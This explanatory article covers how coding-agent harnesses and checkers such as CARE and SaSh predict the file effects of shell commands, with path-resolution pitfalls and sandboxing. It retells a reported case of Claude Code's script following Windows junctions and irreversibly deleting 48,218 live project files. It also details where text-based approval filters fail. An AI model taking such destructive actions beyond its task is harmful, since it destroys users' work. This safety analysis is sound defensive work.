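The shell handles `rm notes.txt` and `cat notes.txt` the same way, by looking up a program by name and passing it one string. Smoosh's rules process the two commands identically, up to the request for the operating system to start the program. What the program does before it returns an exit status is outside the shell language, so even a complete and correct semantics of the shell cannot show that `rm` deletes the file and `cat` prints it.

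The gap also affects later commands, because a program's output can become part of them and its exit status can decide whether they run. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues give an example in another attempted repair of the Steam script. The script runs `lsb_release -a`, which prints details of the Linux distribution, and searches the output for a line beginning with "desc" to choose the right subdirectory to delete. The real line begins with "Description", with a capital D, so the search finds nothing and the script never adds the subdirectory to the path. Every shell construct in the script works as the standard requires, so an analysis needs a description of what `lsb_release` prints to find the mistake.

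A predictor needs rules for the shell and specifications for the programs it runs. POSIX documents 160 utilities, but agents also use compilers, package managers and scripts they have just written. For some programs, no fixed specification can list the effects. For instance, `make` passes the commands in the Makefile to a new shell, which expands them and may start other programs.

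## Where does a path really lead?

Expanding every word of a command correctly and having an accurate specification for the program it starts are not enough to identify the files it will affect. For example, a predictor may establish that `rm` will receive the path `data/../notes.txt` and delete the file there, but not which file that is. The operating system looks up a path afresh each time a program uses it, and the result depends on the working directory, on links and on which disks the system has attached where.

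### How Linux resolves a path

The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* sets out the procedure. The kernel, the core of the operating system, treats the path as a series of components separated by slashes. It starts at the root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise at the working directory. It then looks up each component in the directory it has reached so far:

- If the component is a directory, the kernel moves into it.
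- If it is a symbolic link, the kernel resolves the path stored in the link and continues from wherever that leads.
- If it is `..`, the kernel moves to the parent of the directory it has reached.

The last component of a path doesn't have to exist, because the program may be about to create it. A symbolic link can lead to another link, and Linux returns an error if it has to follow more than 40 of them to resolve one path, which also stops it from following a loop forever.

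Many programs simplify paths as text, without reading the disk. They remove each `..` together with the component before it, so `a/b/../c` becomes `a/c`. This is fast, but it can give the wrong answer if the removed component is a link.

Take a project directory, `/home/ana/app`, with a symbolic link called `data` that points to `/mnt/archive/2025`. Both `/home/ana/app` and `/mnt/archive` contain a file called `notes.txt`. An agent runs this command:

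`rm /home/ana/app/data/../notes.txt`

Tidied as text, the path is `/home/ana/app/notes.txt`, the project's own notes. The kernel gets a different result:

| Component | What the kernel finds | Directory reached |
|---|---|---|
| `home`, `ana`, `app` | ordinary directories | `/home/ana/app` |
| `data` | a link to `/mnt/archive/2025` | `/mnt/archive/2025` |
| `..` | the parent directory | `/mnt/archive` |
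| `notes.txt` | a file, the final component | `/mnt/archive` |

The command deletes `/mnt/archive/notes.txt`. A prediction based on the tidied text contains one false alarm and one miss, so its precision and recall are both 0.

The shell adds a complication of its own. Under the POSIX standard, its built-in `cd` command handles `..` as text by default, while `rm` passes the path to the kernel unchanged. Starting from `/home/ana/app`, three similar commands therefore have different results:

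- `rm data/../notes.txt` deletes the archive's notes.
- `cd data/.. && rm notes.txt` deletes the project's notes.
- `cd data && rm ../notes.txt` deletes the archive's notes, although `pwd`, which prints the working directory, would print `/home/ana/app/data` just before the deletion.

Relative paths also depend on a working directory that doesn't appear in the command's text. A process inherits its working directory from the process that started it, and a later `cd` in the new process does not affect the old one. If a harness starts a fresh shell for each command, an agent that runs `cd build` and then, in a separate call, `rm -rf *` will delete the contents of whichever directory the second shell started in. A harness that keeps one shell open avoids this, but then an approver has to know about every earlier `cd`.

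### Several names for one file

A symbolic link contains the name of another file. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and according to the manual page *symlink(7)*, it is indistinguishable from the first. If `copy.txt` is a hard link to `notes.txt`, then `rm copy.txt` removes only that name, and the contents are still available as `notes.txt`. But `echo done > copy.txt` replaces the contents under both names.

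Hard links are awkward for an effect set that identifies files by their paths. If `copy.txt` and `notes.txt` are hard links to the same file, a prediction that `copy.txt` will change is correct but leaves out `notes.txt`, which may be in another project. Resolving the path doesn't help, because there is no symbolic link to follow. Linux records how many names a file has, so a predictor can tell that other names exist, but finding them may require searching the whole filesystem. The problem is limited in scope because hard links can't refer to directories or to files on another filesystem.

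Mounting attaches a filesystem, such as the one on an external drive, to a directory called the mount point. The directory's path then leads to the drive. A mount point looks like any other directory to a program walking through a file tree, so rules about links don't protect the files behind it. This is why the Steam updater could empty keyvin's backup drive under `/media`. The `--one-file-system` option in GNU `rm` skips directories on other filesystems during a recursive deletion, and would probably have protected the drive.

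Even a path that starts at the root can be ambiguous. A process can have its own root directory and mounts, as programs in containers usually do. The path `/data` may then lead to one directory for the harness and another for a command it starts in a container. An approver that looks up the path from outside the container would then examine the wrong files.

Whether two paths lead to the same file can also depend on letter case. Linux normally treats `README.md` and `readme.md` as different files, whereas macOS and Windows treat them as the same file by default. In a directory that contains `README.md`, the command `echo draft > readme.md` creates a second file on Linux but overwrites the existing one on a typical Mac. A predictor that compares names as text would predict a harmless new file in both cases.

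### Which commands follow links

A command given a symbolic link can act on the link itself or on its target. The kernel nearly always follows links in the earlier components of a path. Whether it follows a link in the last component depends on the operation. Opening a file follows the link, but deleting or renaming does not.

Commands inherit these differences and add their own conventions. The table shows what the usual Linux versions do with the link `data` from the example above, assuming `old` and `copy` do not exist yet.

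| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `rm -r data` | deletes the link and leaves the archive alone |
| `rm -r data/*` | deletes the archive's files, except hidden ones |
| `mv data old` | renames the link |
| `cp -R data copy` | creates a second link to the archive |
| `cp -RL data copy` | copies the archive's files |
| `tar -cf a.tar data` | stores the link |
| `tar -chf a.tar data` | stores the archive's files |

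If `data` is a symbolic link to a directory holding a year of records, `rm -r data` removes only the link, but `rm -r data/*` removes the records. In the second command, the shell replaces the pattern with paths such as `data/january.csv`. Because `data` is no longer the last component of the path, the kernel follows the link to reach each file before `rm` removes it. The manual page's statement that `rm` never follows a symbolic link is therefore true only of the first command.

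An agent that backs up files before deleting them can still lose them because of how `cp` handles links. If `data` is a symbolic link to a directory, an agent might run `cp -R data backup` and, once that has succeeded, `rm -r data/*`. The first command copies only the link, so `backup` points to the same directory that the second command empties. To predict the loss, a predictor would need to know that `cp -R` preserves links.

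Writing has similar traps. If `latest.txt` is a link to a report, `cp new.txt latest.txt` overwrites the report, while `mv new.txt latest.txt` replaces the link and leaves the report intact.

Command specifications can include all these rules because the rules are stable and documented. Scripts that an agent writes for itself have no such documentation and may not follow the conventions.

### The deletion of 48,000 files

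In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted most of a working project on a Windows computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project analysed historical stock-options data, and the agent had finished most of a series of repairs to it. One remaining job was to rebuild a test environment.

Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed retelling in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy.

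The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows pointers to directories. They led into the live project, presumably to avoid duplicating everything. The agent's script followed the junctions as if they were ordinary folders and deleted the files in the directories they pointed to, instead of the junctions themselves.

The script logged 55,550 deleted files. According to the developer, 7,332 of them were in the old mirror and the other 48,218 were in the live project.

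| Location | Deletions the agent expected | Deletions that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Old mirror | 7,332 | 7,332 |
| Live project | 0 | 48,218 |
| Total | 7,332 | 55,550 |

The expected column is reconstructed from the script's purpose, because nobody has published a forecast by the agent. On these figures, the reconstructed forecast had a precision of 1, because every file the agent meant to delete did disappear. Its recall was only 0.13, because those files made up just 13% of the deletions. Checking afterwards that the old mirror was gone would not have revealed the other deletions.

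The deletion took 103 seconds, at more than 450 live files per second, so a person watching the screen could hardly have stopped it in time. After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, according to Antipov's Russian version, and admitted "I broke something", as Fadilpašić's headline puts it.

The script also damaged `.git`, the directory where the version-control system Git stores the saved versions of a project's files as a database of objects. SC Media UK reports that the deletion corrupted this database and made the project's history unrecoverable. Developers can normally restore an earlier version of a lost file from `.git`, but here the script had damaged both the files and their history. The developer also admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

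All of these figures come from the developer. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces them to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and SC Media UK relies on TechRadar, so the additional coverage adds little evidence. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The totals add up and the mechanism is familiar, but only the developer's account supports the division between mirror and live files.

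The reports also differ slightly over what the script failed to recognise. A French account, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, refers to certain symbolic links. Windows has both symbolic links and junctions, and a test for one does not necessarily detect the other. In Python, for example, `os.path.islink` returns false for a junction, and there was no separate function for junctions until version 3.12 added `os.path.isjunction`. A script could therefore check for links and still follow all 614 junctions. It is unclear whether this script had such a check.

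Predicting the script's effects required knowing both that the mirror contained junctions and how the script treated them, so neither reading the script closely nor listing the junctions would have been enough alone. The script could also have avoided the problem by resolving each directory's real location before entering it. The first junction would have resolved to a location outside the mirror, and the script could have stopped before entering it.

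### Checking that a path stays inside a directory

That protection requires testing whether one path lies inside another. Harnesses and file tools need the same test when a user gives them access to a single directory. A faulty test allows path traversal, in which a program that should stay within a directory accepts a path that leads outside it.

The simplest test accepts every path that begins with the name of the allowed directory. If that directory is `/work/app`, the test also accepts `/work/app-old/notes.txt`, which is in a different directory. Adding a slash to the end of the allowed name solves this particular problem.

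It doesn't handle `..`, which can lead back out of the directory even when the path starts inside it. Normalizing the path as text before comparing it handles the simple cases, but can fail when the path contains a link. In the `notes.txt` example, the normalized path was inside the project, but the file was in the archive.

The program has to canonicalise the path, which means using the operating system to resolve every link and `..` to a real location. It does the same for the allowed directory and compares the two paths component by component. For a file that does not exist yet, it can canonicalise the parent directory instead.

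Two flaws published in July 2025 show what happens without these steps. Both affected the Filesystem server, which lets a language model read and write files within directories the user has allowed. The server is one of the reference implementations of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

The first flaw was in how the server compared path names. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability catalogue, warns of access to unintended files "in cases where the prefix matches an allowed directory". The security company SentinelOne explains in *CVE-2025-53110* that the server simply matched the prefix as text instead of doing a proper canonicalisation check.

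According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), the second flaw was that symbolic links within the allowed directories could give access to unintended files. Every component of the requested path could be inside an allowed directory, and the path could still lead somewhere else. OSV lists the severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation (GCVE, 2025).

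Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the problems, and the maintainers fixed them. NVD and OSV both list the fixed versions as 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.3 instead of 0.6.4, so anyone still on the older numbering would be better off moving to the 2025 release.

The Filesystem server does not use a shell to interpret its requests, and the path in each request is explicit, with no variables or wildcards to expand. Even so, an approver could not tell from the text alone which file the server would open.

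### The check-to-use gap

Canonicalisation resolves a path correctly at the moment of the check. If the program then passes the original path to another operation, the kernel resolves it again, and it may now lead somewhere else. The time between the two resolutions is the check-to-use gap.

A path's target can change between approval and execution even without an attacker. Many servers have a link called `current` that points to the version of the software in use. An agent might propose to delete `current/cache` while the link points to version 41. The approver resolves the path and agrees. Before the command runs, an update redirects the link to version 42, and the command deletes the new version's cache. If the approver is a person who steps away, the gap between resolving the path and running the command can last half an hour.

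Using the canonical path for the deletion closes part of the gap, because that path doesn't go through `current`. But another process can still rename a directory in the canonical path or replace it with a link. Checking again just before the deletion shortens the gap but doesn't remove it.

A directory handle is a better solution. A program opens a directory once and gets a number that refers to the directory itself, not to its name. It can then open or delete files relative to that handle. If someone renames the directory or puts another in its place, the handle still refers to the original.

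The part of the path below the handle can still contain links. Linux 5.6 introduced a system call, or request to the kernel, that deals with these as well. The manual page *openat2(2)* describes the flags with which a program can restrict how the kernel resolves a path:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | refuses any path that leaves the directory given by the handle |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | treats that directory as the root, so that links and `..` cannot lead above it |
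| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | refuses any path that requires following a symbolic link |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | refuses any path that crosses a mount point |

The kernel applies these restrictions while it resolves the path and returns a handle to the file it found, so the program can use the file without resolving the path again and possibly reaching a different one. With either of the first two flags, if something changes during the lookup and the kernel cannot verify that a `..` stayed inside, it returns an error and the program can try again.

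`openat2` can open files and directories but not delete them. To delete a file, a program can use `openat2` to open the parent directory, then delete the file by name relative to the new handle. Deletion does not follow a link at that name, so it stays within the directory. Another process could still replace the file with a different one of the same name just beforehand, so the method guarantees where the deletion happens but not what the deleted file contains.

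Strict flags cause false alarms. Users rely on symbolic links for many ordinary purposes, so the manual recommends making the ban on them configurable. An operating system update may turn a directory into a link, which would break a program that worked the day before. The checks are also hard to write correctly, even for kernel developers. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, had an earlier flag for the same purpose, but a bug made it effectively insecure until version 13 replaced it.

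A harness can use `openat2` in its own file tools, but it can't make every program an agent starts do the same. `rm`, `make` and newly written scripts open and delete files in their usual way, so the kernel has to restrict them. Landlock, available since Linux 5.13, lets a program limit itself to certain directories before it starts a command, and the limits also apply to every process the command starts. The kernel enforces these limits during each operation, after following any links, so the approver doesn't have to resolve the paths in advance.

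Neither Landlock nor `openat2` solves the problem of hard links. If a file inside the allowed directory has a second name outside it, a command can change the file's contents under both names without using a path that leaves the directory.

Access rules would have suited the September rebuild well. The agent needed to read the live project and write to the mirror, so a rule allowing only that would have made 48,218 deletions fail with errors. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only inside WSL2, the system's environment for running Linux programs.

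## How much can be told from the command's text alone?

The text filters in most harnesses are fast and don't have to run anything, but they use very little of the system state, which limits what anyone can conclude from them about a command's effects.

### The filters that harnesses ship

Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules in six harnesses. Users can add their own, in a format that differs between products.

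| Harness | Default rules | Form of users' own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 | wildcards |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | regular expressions |
| Codex | 120 | prefixes |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | regular expressions |
| OpenCode | 10 | wildcards |
| Cursor | none | wildcards, only for allowing |

The counts are a poor guide to how cautious a product is. For example, OpenCode asks the user about any action that no rule covers, so a short list can produce more questions than a long one.

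A rule pairs a pattern with a decision, usually to allow the command, deny it or ask the user. In Claude Code, the pattern `Bash(git log *)` covers all commands that begin with `git log`. If several rules match, Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar order for Codex, while Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority number, according to Google's *Policy engine*.

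The decisions also differ between products. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that setting a command to `false` in VS Code makes the program ask before running the command but does not block it. In Codex, an allow rule lets a command run both without asking and outside the sandbox.

Anyone who writes one of these rules is assuming something about the effects of the commands it matches, even though the rule itself doesn't predict them. An allow rule is safe only if the may set of every matching command is harmless, meaning that the command's effects are acceptable in every system state that might arise. This is nearly true for `git log *`, which displays a project's history, but not for `git *`, which also matches `git clean -fd`, a command that deletes files Git isn't tracking. A deny rule for `rm *` blocks even the `rm` deletions that the task needs. An ask rule leaves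 the user to predict the effects.

Allow rules can also become outdated. When Claude Code asks whether to run `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, it offers to save a rule that allows such commands in later sessions. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project's `package.json` file specifies. If that script changes, the rule still allows the command, so the check-to-use gap lasts as long as the rule does.

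Filters also have to account for the shell's grammar. Claude Code and Codex both split chained commands, so permission for `git add` does not extend to `git add . && rm -rf /`. Codex does this only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, Codex treats it as one unit without interpreting it. This applies to the cleanup command `rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*`, which has both a variable and a wildcard.

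Claude Code's filter handles some of the shell's pitfalls. It normally runs `find` without prompting the user, but it prompts if the command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could expand the wildcard to a filename that `find` treats as an option, such as `-delete`. It also checks redirection targets against the rules for editing files, and it resolves symbolic links and Windows junctions when it applies those rules. These checks don't cover files that a Python script opens itself.

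Rules that match a command's text can't guarantee a restriction, because many different commands have the same effect. Anthropic's documentation states that a Bash rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", and Microsoft calls automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Both recommend a sandbox when a restriction has to hold.

### How CARE scores a command

A checker can get more out of a command's text by combining several clues. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker for individual Bash commands. It receives the command and a little information about the filesystem, but not the user's request or the conversation.

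CARE first normalises the command without running any of it. It removes wrappers such as `bash -c "..."`, tidies quotation marks and escapes, and decodes simple encodings. A parser then turns the result into a syntax tree, which shows the programs, arguments, redirections and nested commands. CARE blocks commands that it can't parse if they contain high-risk words. ShellCheck, a tool that finds mistakes in shell scripts, also parses commands, but it doesn't decide whether they may run.

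Otherwise it calculates four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Class | what the program is generally used for | reading files 0, copying files 0.15, network transfers 0.40, changing permissions 0.75, wiping a disk 1 |
| Path | how sensitive the named paths are, and whether the command reads or writes them | anything in the project 0, reading in `/etc` 0.10, writing there 0.70, cloud credentials 0.85 |
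| Pattern | the strongest match among 139 known dangerous patterns | full weight for patterns from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and 60% for the researchers' own |
| Structure | the riskiest construction in the syntax tree | an ordinary pipe 0.05, a nested command 0.30, `eval` (which runs text as a command) 0.90 |

The class score comes from a list of about 250 program names, and certain options and targets raise it. For the path score, CARE expands `~`, makes relative paths absolute and resolves links, then takes the score of the most sensitive path. It combines the four scores as a weighted sum:

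score = 0.3 × class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Anything in between gets a provisional warning. The score is a weighted sum, not a probability. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds by trying them on a separate set of commands.

With these weights, one alarming clue is not enough to reach 0.35. For `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account, the path score contributes only 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. CARE therefore has further rules for the middle band. It denies a command in that band if the command touches secrets, writes to a protected path, matches a strong pattern from a public catalogue, or belongs to a high-risk class with a class score of at least 0.70. It sends the remaining cases to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with instructions to answer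 "dangerous" when in doubt.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples copies a build to another computer:

`rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`

The command's class score is 0.40, for a network transfer, and its pattern score is 0.75, for a copy between machines. The other two scores are 0. The weighted total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial, and none of the further rules applies. The language model classifies the command as safe, and CARE allows it. CARE never determines which files in `/data/` the copy will overwrite.

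### CARE's results

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands that they had not used for tuning, 220 labelled dangerous and 329 labelled safe. They report F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The false-positive rate is the share of safe commands that the checker blocked. They also ran a static-only version, which blocks every command in the middle band without consulting the language model. The counts below follow from the published rates.

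| | Full CARE | Static only |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 167 of 220 | 167 of 220 |
| Safe commands blocked | 3 of 329 | 6 of 329 |
| False-positive rate | 0.91% | 1.82% |
| F1 | 85.64% | 84.99% |
| Mean time per command | 2.32 ms | 0.34 ms |

Nearly everything CARE blocked was labelled dangerous, but it let about a quarter of the dangerous commands through. The language model judged only 23 commands and overturned 3 denials, all of harmless `rsync` transfers. Three cases are too few to make a statistically significant difference. When the same model judged every command by itself, with a list of threats to look for, its F1 was 73.09% and it blocked 11.25% of the safe commands.

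Most of CARE's performance comes from information about what a program is normally used for. The static version's F1 falls from 84.99% to 58.31% without the class score and to 68.04% without the path score, but only to 83.20% without both the structure score and the syntax tree.

The misses are hard to fix by lowering the warning threshold. Changing it from 0.15 to 0.10 catches 213 of the 220 dangerous commands but also blocks 76 of the 329 safe ones. CARE's four scores don't reliably distinguish the 46 dangerous commands that score between 0.10 and 0.15 from the 70 safe ones in the same range.

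Liu and colleagues estimate from their main results that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands, full CARE would stop 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its denials would therefore be wrong. The real number of false alarms could be higher, since CARE blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe commands in three further collections, although the researchers had deliberately included some that look dangerous.

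They also tested CARE on 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote in response to requests for attacks. They ran the commands in a sandbox and counted a command as harm if the checker allowed it and it ran successfully. Without a checker, this happened for 74.83% of the commands. Static-only CARE reduced the figure to 37.33%, but full CARE reduced it only to 52.50%. With full CARE, 91 more commands ran successfully because the language model approved commands that the static version would have blocked. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language model may have been too lenient because it had also written the commands.

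The static version is therefore the better choice against this kind of attack, though it causes a few more interruptions. In a separate test with 300 harmless tasks, it refused 7 commands and full CARE refused 1.

### What the labels mean

The F1 figure measures how often CARE agreed with the labels, which mostly reflect where Liu and colleagues found the commands. Of the 220 dangerous commands, 137 come from Atomic Red Team, a library of tests that imitate attackers, and 71 from a collection of attacks for testing coding agents. The researchers added the other 12 themselves. Nearly all the safe commands come from NL2Bash, which pairs descriptions of everyday tasks with commands.

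Each label therefore applies to the command's text, whatever the state of the machine. `rm -rf /var/log/*` is labeled dangerous, although an administrator might want to run it on a test machine with a full disk. In one of the further collections, a command that deletes every `.tmp` file under `/tmp` is labeled safe, although a running program may still need those files.

The test set also represents attacks much better than mistakes. Most of its dangerous commands are things an intruder would do, whereas many of the incident reports describe an ordinary command run in the wrong place. CARE's path score is 0 for everything inside the project directory, but more than half of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' reports happened there.

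Even perfect agreement with the labels would not show that a checker had predicted any effects. CARE returns a verdict and a record of its reasons, but no list of predicted effects. If it blocks the cleanup command `rm -rf "$OUT"/*tmp*` and the label is "dangerous", the test counts a success, even though nothing in the verdict shows that the command would have deleted `invoice.tmpl`. To measure precision and recall for effects, the researchers would have had to run each command in a known state and compare its real changes with a predicted list. The sandbox test ran the commands but recorded only whether they succeeded, so a command that only listed a directory would presumably count as harm.

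CARE probably also gives the same verdict whether OUT is `build` or empty. Liu and colleagues list the system information it uses: the project's location, the home directory and the filesystem data needed to resolve links. The list doesn't include ordinary variables such as OUT.

### One command in two projects

If a command takes its instructions from a file, its text and the values of its variables are not enough to predict its effects. In the two projects that Wu and colleagues compare, the Makefile determines whether `make clean && make` deletes only `build/`, which `make` can rebuild, or `src/` and `.git/`.

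An allow rule for `make` lets both commands run, and a deny rule blocks both. An ask rule shows the user the same line in each project. CARE's four scores are also identical, because none depends on the Makefile's contents. If a test consisted of these two cases, one labelled dangerous and the other safe, a checker that used only the text could reach an F1 of at most 67%, by blocking both.

Tests made of command strings don't show this problem, because each string can sensibly have only one label. Liu and colleagues labelled all the everyday developer commands in their test set safe, including `make`. A checker that approved every use of `make` would be right on that test set, but it would also approve a `make` command that deletes `src/` and `.git/`. When Wu and colleagues tested CARE on tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command runs, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks still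 ended in harm.

A checker could tell these two projects apart by also reading the Makefile. But a Makefile can include other files, and its commands may run a script or a compiled program, so the checker would have to analyse those too.

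## Can symbolic execution find the damage before a script runs?

A checker can't tell what DIR will contain from the line `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` alone. Earlier lines of the script often determine the value or at least narrow it down, and symbolic execution analyzes those lines without running them. Lazarek and colleagues built SaSh, which applies this technique to shell scripts to find bugs such as the one in the Steam updater.

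### Unknown values, forks and a solver

A test runs a program with one particular set of inputs. Symbolic execution gives each unknown input a symbol, such as *x*, and works out what the program would do with the symbol in place of a value. Take a script that empties the directory named in its first argument, `$1`:

`DIR="$1"`

`if [ "$DIR" = "" ]; then echo "No directory given"; fi`

`rm -rf "$DIR"/*`

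The programmer forgot to stop the script after printing the message. A test with the argument `build` would not reveal the mistake.

In the symbolic version, DIR has the value *x*. At the `if`, *x* may or may not be empty, so the analysis forks and follows both branches. For each branch it keeps a path condition, which must be true for a run to take that branch. Here the conditions are *x* = "" and *x* ≠ "". Both paths reach the deletion, whose target is *x* followed by `/*`.

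The analysis then calls a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. It can check two different things about each path:

| Path condition | Could the command empty the root directory? | Could it leave the root directory alone? |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = "" | yes | no |
| *x* ≠ "" | yes, if *x* is `/` | yes, for example if *x* is `build` |

A tool that warned whenever damage was possible would flag both paths. The warning about *x* ≠ "" would be of little use, because that path does the damage only if someone runs the script with `/` as its argument. A tool that warned only when a path made the damage unavoidable would flag just the path where *x* is empty. SaSh generally works this way, in effect checking the must set of one path at a time. The script empties the root directory in every state where *x* is empty, though not in every state overall.

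If the programmer adds `exit 1` after the message, the path with the empty value ends before the deletion, so no warning is needed.

The main difficulty is the number of paths, which can double at each two-way branch. Ten such branches in a row give up to 1,024 paths. The Steam updater has 83 branching points before its deletion command, which would give about 10²⁵ paths if all of them were two-way and independent.

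Researchers already use symbolic execution on many other kinds of program, and *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) lists work on Java bytecode and compiled binaries. KLEE, a well-known tool from 2008, analyses LLVM bytecode, an intermediate form that compilers produce from languages such as C. It models the operating system at the level of system calls. A tool for shell scripts also needs a description of what programs such as `rm` do, because the rules of the shell language don't include this.

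### Command specifications

SaSh gets this information from command specifications. Each one covers a particular form of a command and has three parts: a condition that should hold before the command runs, the changes if it succeeds, and the changes if it fails. For `rm`, Lazarek and colleagues give these two, shown here for a single path *p*:

`rm p`: *p* ↦ fileᵣ ↠ ⟨*p* ↦ del, ⊤⟩

`rm -r p`: *p* ↦ (dir ∨ fileᵣ) ↠ ⟨*p* ↦ del, ⊤⟩

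The part before the double-headed arrow is the condition. For `rm -r`, the path should lead to a directory or to a file that the script has already read (marked by the small r). The brackets contain the two outcomes. On success the path is in the state "deleted". On failure nothing changes, which is written as ⊤ (true) because it adds no constraint. The options `-f`, `-i` and `-v` do not change the specification.

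The requirement that a file has been read is a rough test for data loss; `rm` itself has no such rule. If a script creates a file and deletes it before anything has read it, the contents were probably lost without being used. SaSh warns only if the requirement cannot be met. It gives no warning when a script starts with `rm notes.txt`, because the state of `notes.txt` is unknown and the file may already have been read.

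SaSh has to know which words are options to pick the right specification, so it assumes that options appear literally in the script and that any unknown word is a path. Shseer, a forerunner of SaSh, makes a similar assumption. Narsipur's *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context* explains that this is risky because `rm $1 $2` could expand to `rm -r file1`, but that considering every such possibility would make the analysis intractable.

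Experts write SaSh's specifications by hand, and so far they have covered only a small collection of commands. SaSh treats any other command as having no effects, so it misses whatever that command does. Shseer does the same by default, but has a setting that treats an unknown command as able to do anything. The analysis then discards everything it has inferred about the files, which leaves almost no information about the state in which later commands run. More specifications would help with both problems, and *Caruca* (2025) describes a way to learn them from traced runs.

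### A simplified picture of files and words

SaSh keeps a symbolic state for each execution path through a script. The state includes the path condition, the variables, the functions, the last exit status and a model of the filesystem. The model maps each filesystem path to a state (file, directory, deleted or unknown) and marks the path as read or unread.

This is enough to find some bugs that involve several commands. After `rm a.txt`, the map lists `a.txt` as deleted, so a following `cat a.txt` must fail. In `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt`, the first command leaves an unread file at `x.txt` and the second overwrites it. The specification for `mv` requires an existing destination file to have been read, so SaSh reports possible data loss.

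But the map is flat. It doesn't record that `docs/plan.txt` is inside `docs`, so marking `docs` as deleted doesn't automatically mark the file as deleted. In their earlier workshop paper, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues used a case like this to show what precise analysis could do. Their script runs `rm -r "$1"` and then `cat "$1/config"`, which always fails because the directory is gone.

Rehearsal, a checker for the configuration language Puppet, also used a flat map. Other tools keep more of the file system's structure. The CoLiS tools of Becker and colleagues describe files with constraints on trees, and Shseer uses a graph of locations joined by names. To resolve `/home/../etc`, Shseer follows `home` and then returns to the parent directory. It can also represent `rm foo boo goo` as three separate deletions, some of which may succeed while others fail, whereas SaSh treats the command as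 succeeding or failing as a whole. Narsipur describes Shseer's design but reports no tests, so the benefit of this extra detail is unclear. Neither Shseer nor SaSh has a file state for symbolic links, so neither would follow `data/../notes.txt` to the archive in the earlier example.

SaSh simplifies the shell's expansions as well. If it can't determine the value of a word, it keeps only the known text at the start, the known text at the end, and the range of possible numbers of words after splitting. For example, `$1/usr` becomes an unknown string that ends in `/usr` and may split into one or more words. Such a split is dangerous in `rm -rf $1/usr`. If the value of `$1` ends in a space, `/usr` becomes a separate argument, and the command deletes a system directory. SaSh warns about this kind of bug whenever a split is possible.

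The idea of counting words goes back at least to *ABASH* (Mazurak and Zdancewic, 2007). The ABash tool labels each word of a Bash script by whether it can expand to no words, one word, or two or more, and compares the label with a description of the command's arguments. For example, `tar czf $1 dir` is meant to archive one directory, but if `$1` contains `name.tar dir2`, the archive will include a second directory, which may contain private files. Quoting every variable would prevent this but would break commands such as `mv $FILES "$DIR"`, where the programmer wants the list of files to split, so ABash uses heuristics to guess what the programmer intended. It found bugs in 20 of 49 scripts from the internet, but it doesn't guarantee against missed bugs or false alarms, and Greenberg and Blatt note limitations in its parser and its model of expansion.

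SaSh doesn't check which names in the directory match a wildcard, and represents the result as a single unknown path. It also treats the output of a nested command as unknown unless the specifications of the commands inside specify that output. For arithmetic, it records only that the result is one word, so it doesn't record the change to `n` in `$((n+=1))`.

### Which paths to follow

Even with these simplifications, a long script has too many paths to explore. Lazarek and colleagues reduce the number by building optimistic assumptions into SaSh. It assumes that commands succeed, and considers failure only where the script branches on it, for instance with `if`, `&&` or `||`. It also assumes a favourable environment, and looks for scripts that do harm even then.

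In `cd build; rm -rf *`, the semicolon makes the shell run `rm` whether or not `cd` succeeds. If `cd` fails, `rm` deletes files in the starting directory instead of in `build`. Under the stated rule, SaSh would assume that `cd` succeeds and not analyze the dangerous case.

SaSh also merges paths that differ only in details its model leaves out. For example, if one branch writes 1 to a file and the other writes 2, SaSh merges the two states because its model doesn't include file contents.

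Before the full analysis, SaSh quickly searches for dangerous commands. At each branch, it counts the commands on each side that can be destructive according to their specifications, and follows only the side with more of them. In `if [ -e $X ]; then rm $Y; else echo skip; fi`, it follows the side with `rm`. This search may use up to a third of the time allowed. SaSh then explores the script more evenly with part of the remaining time and leaves the rest for the solver.

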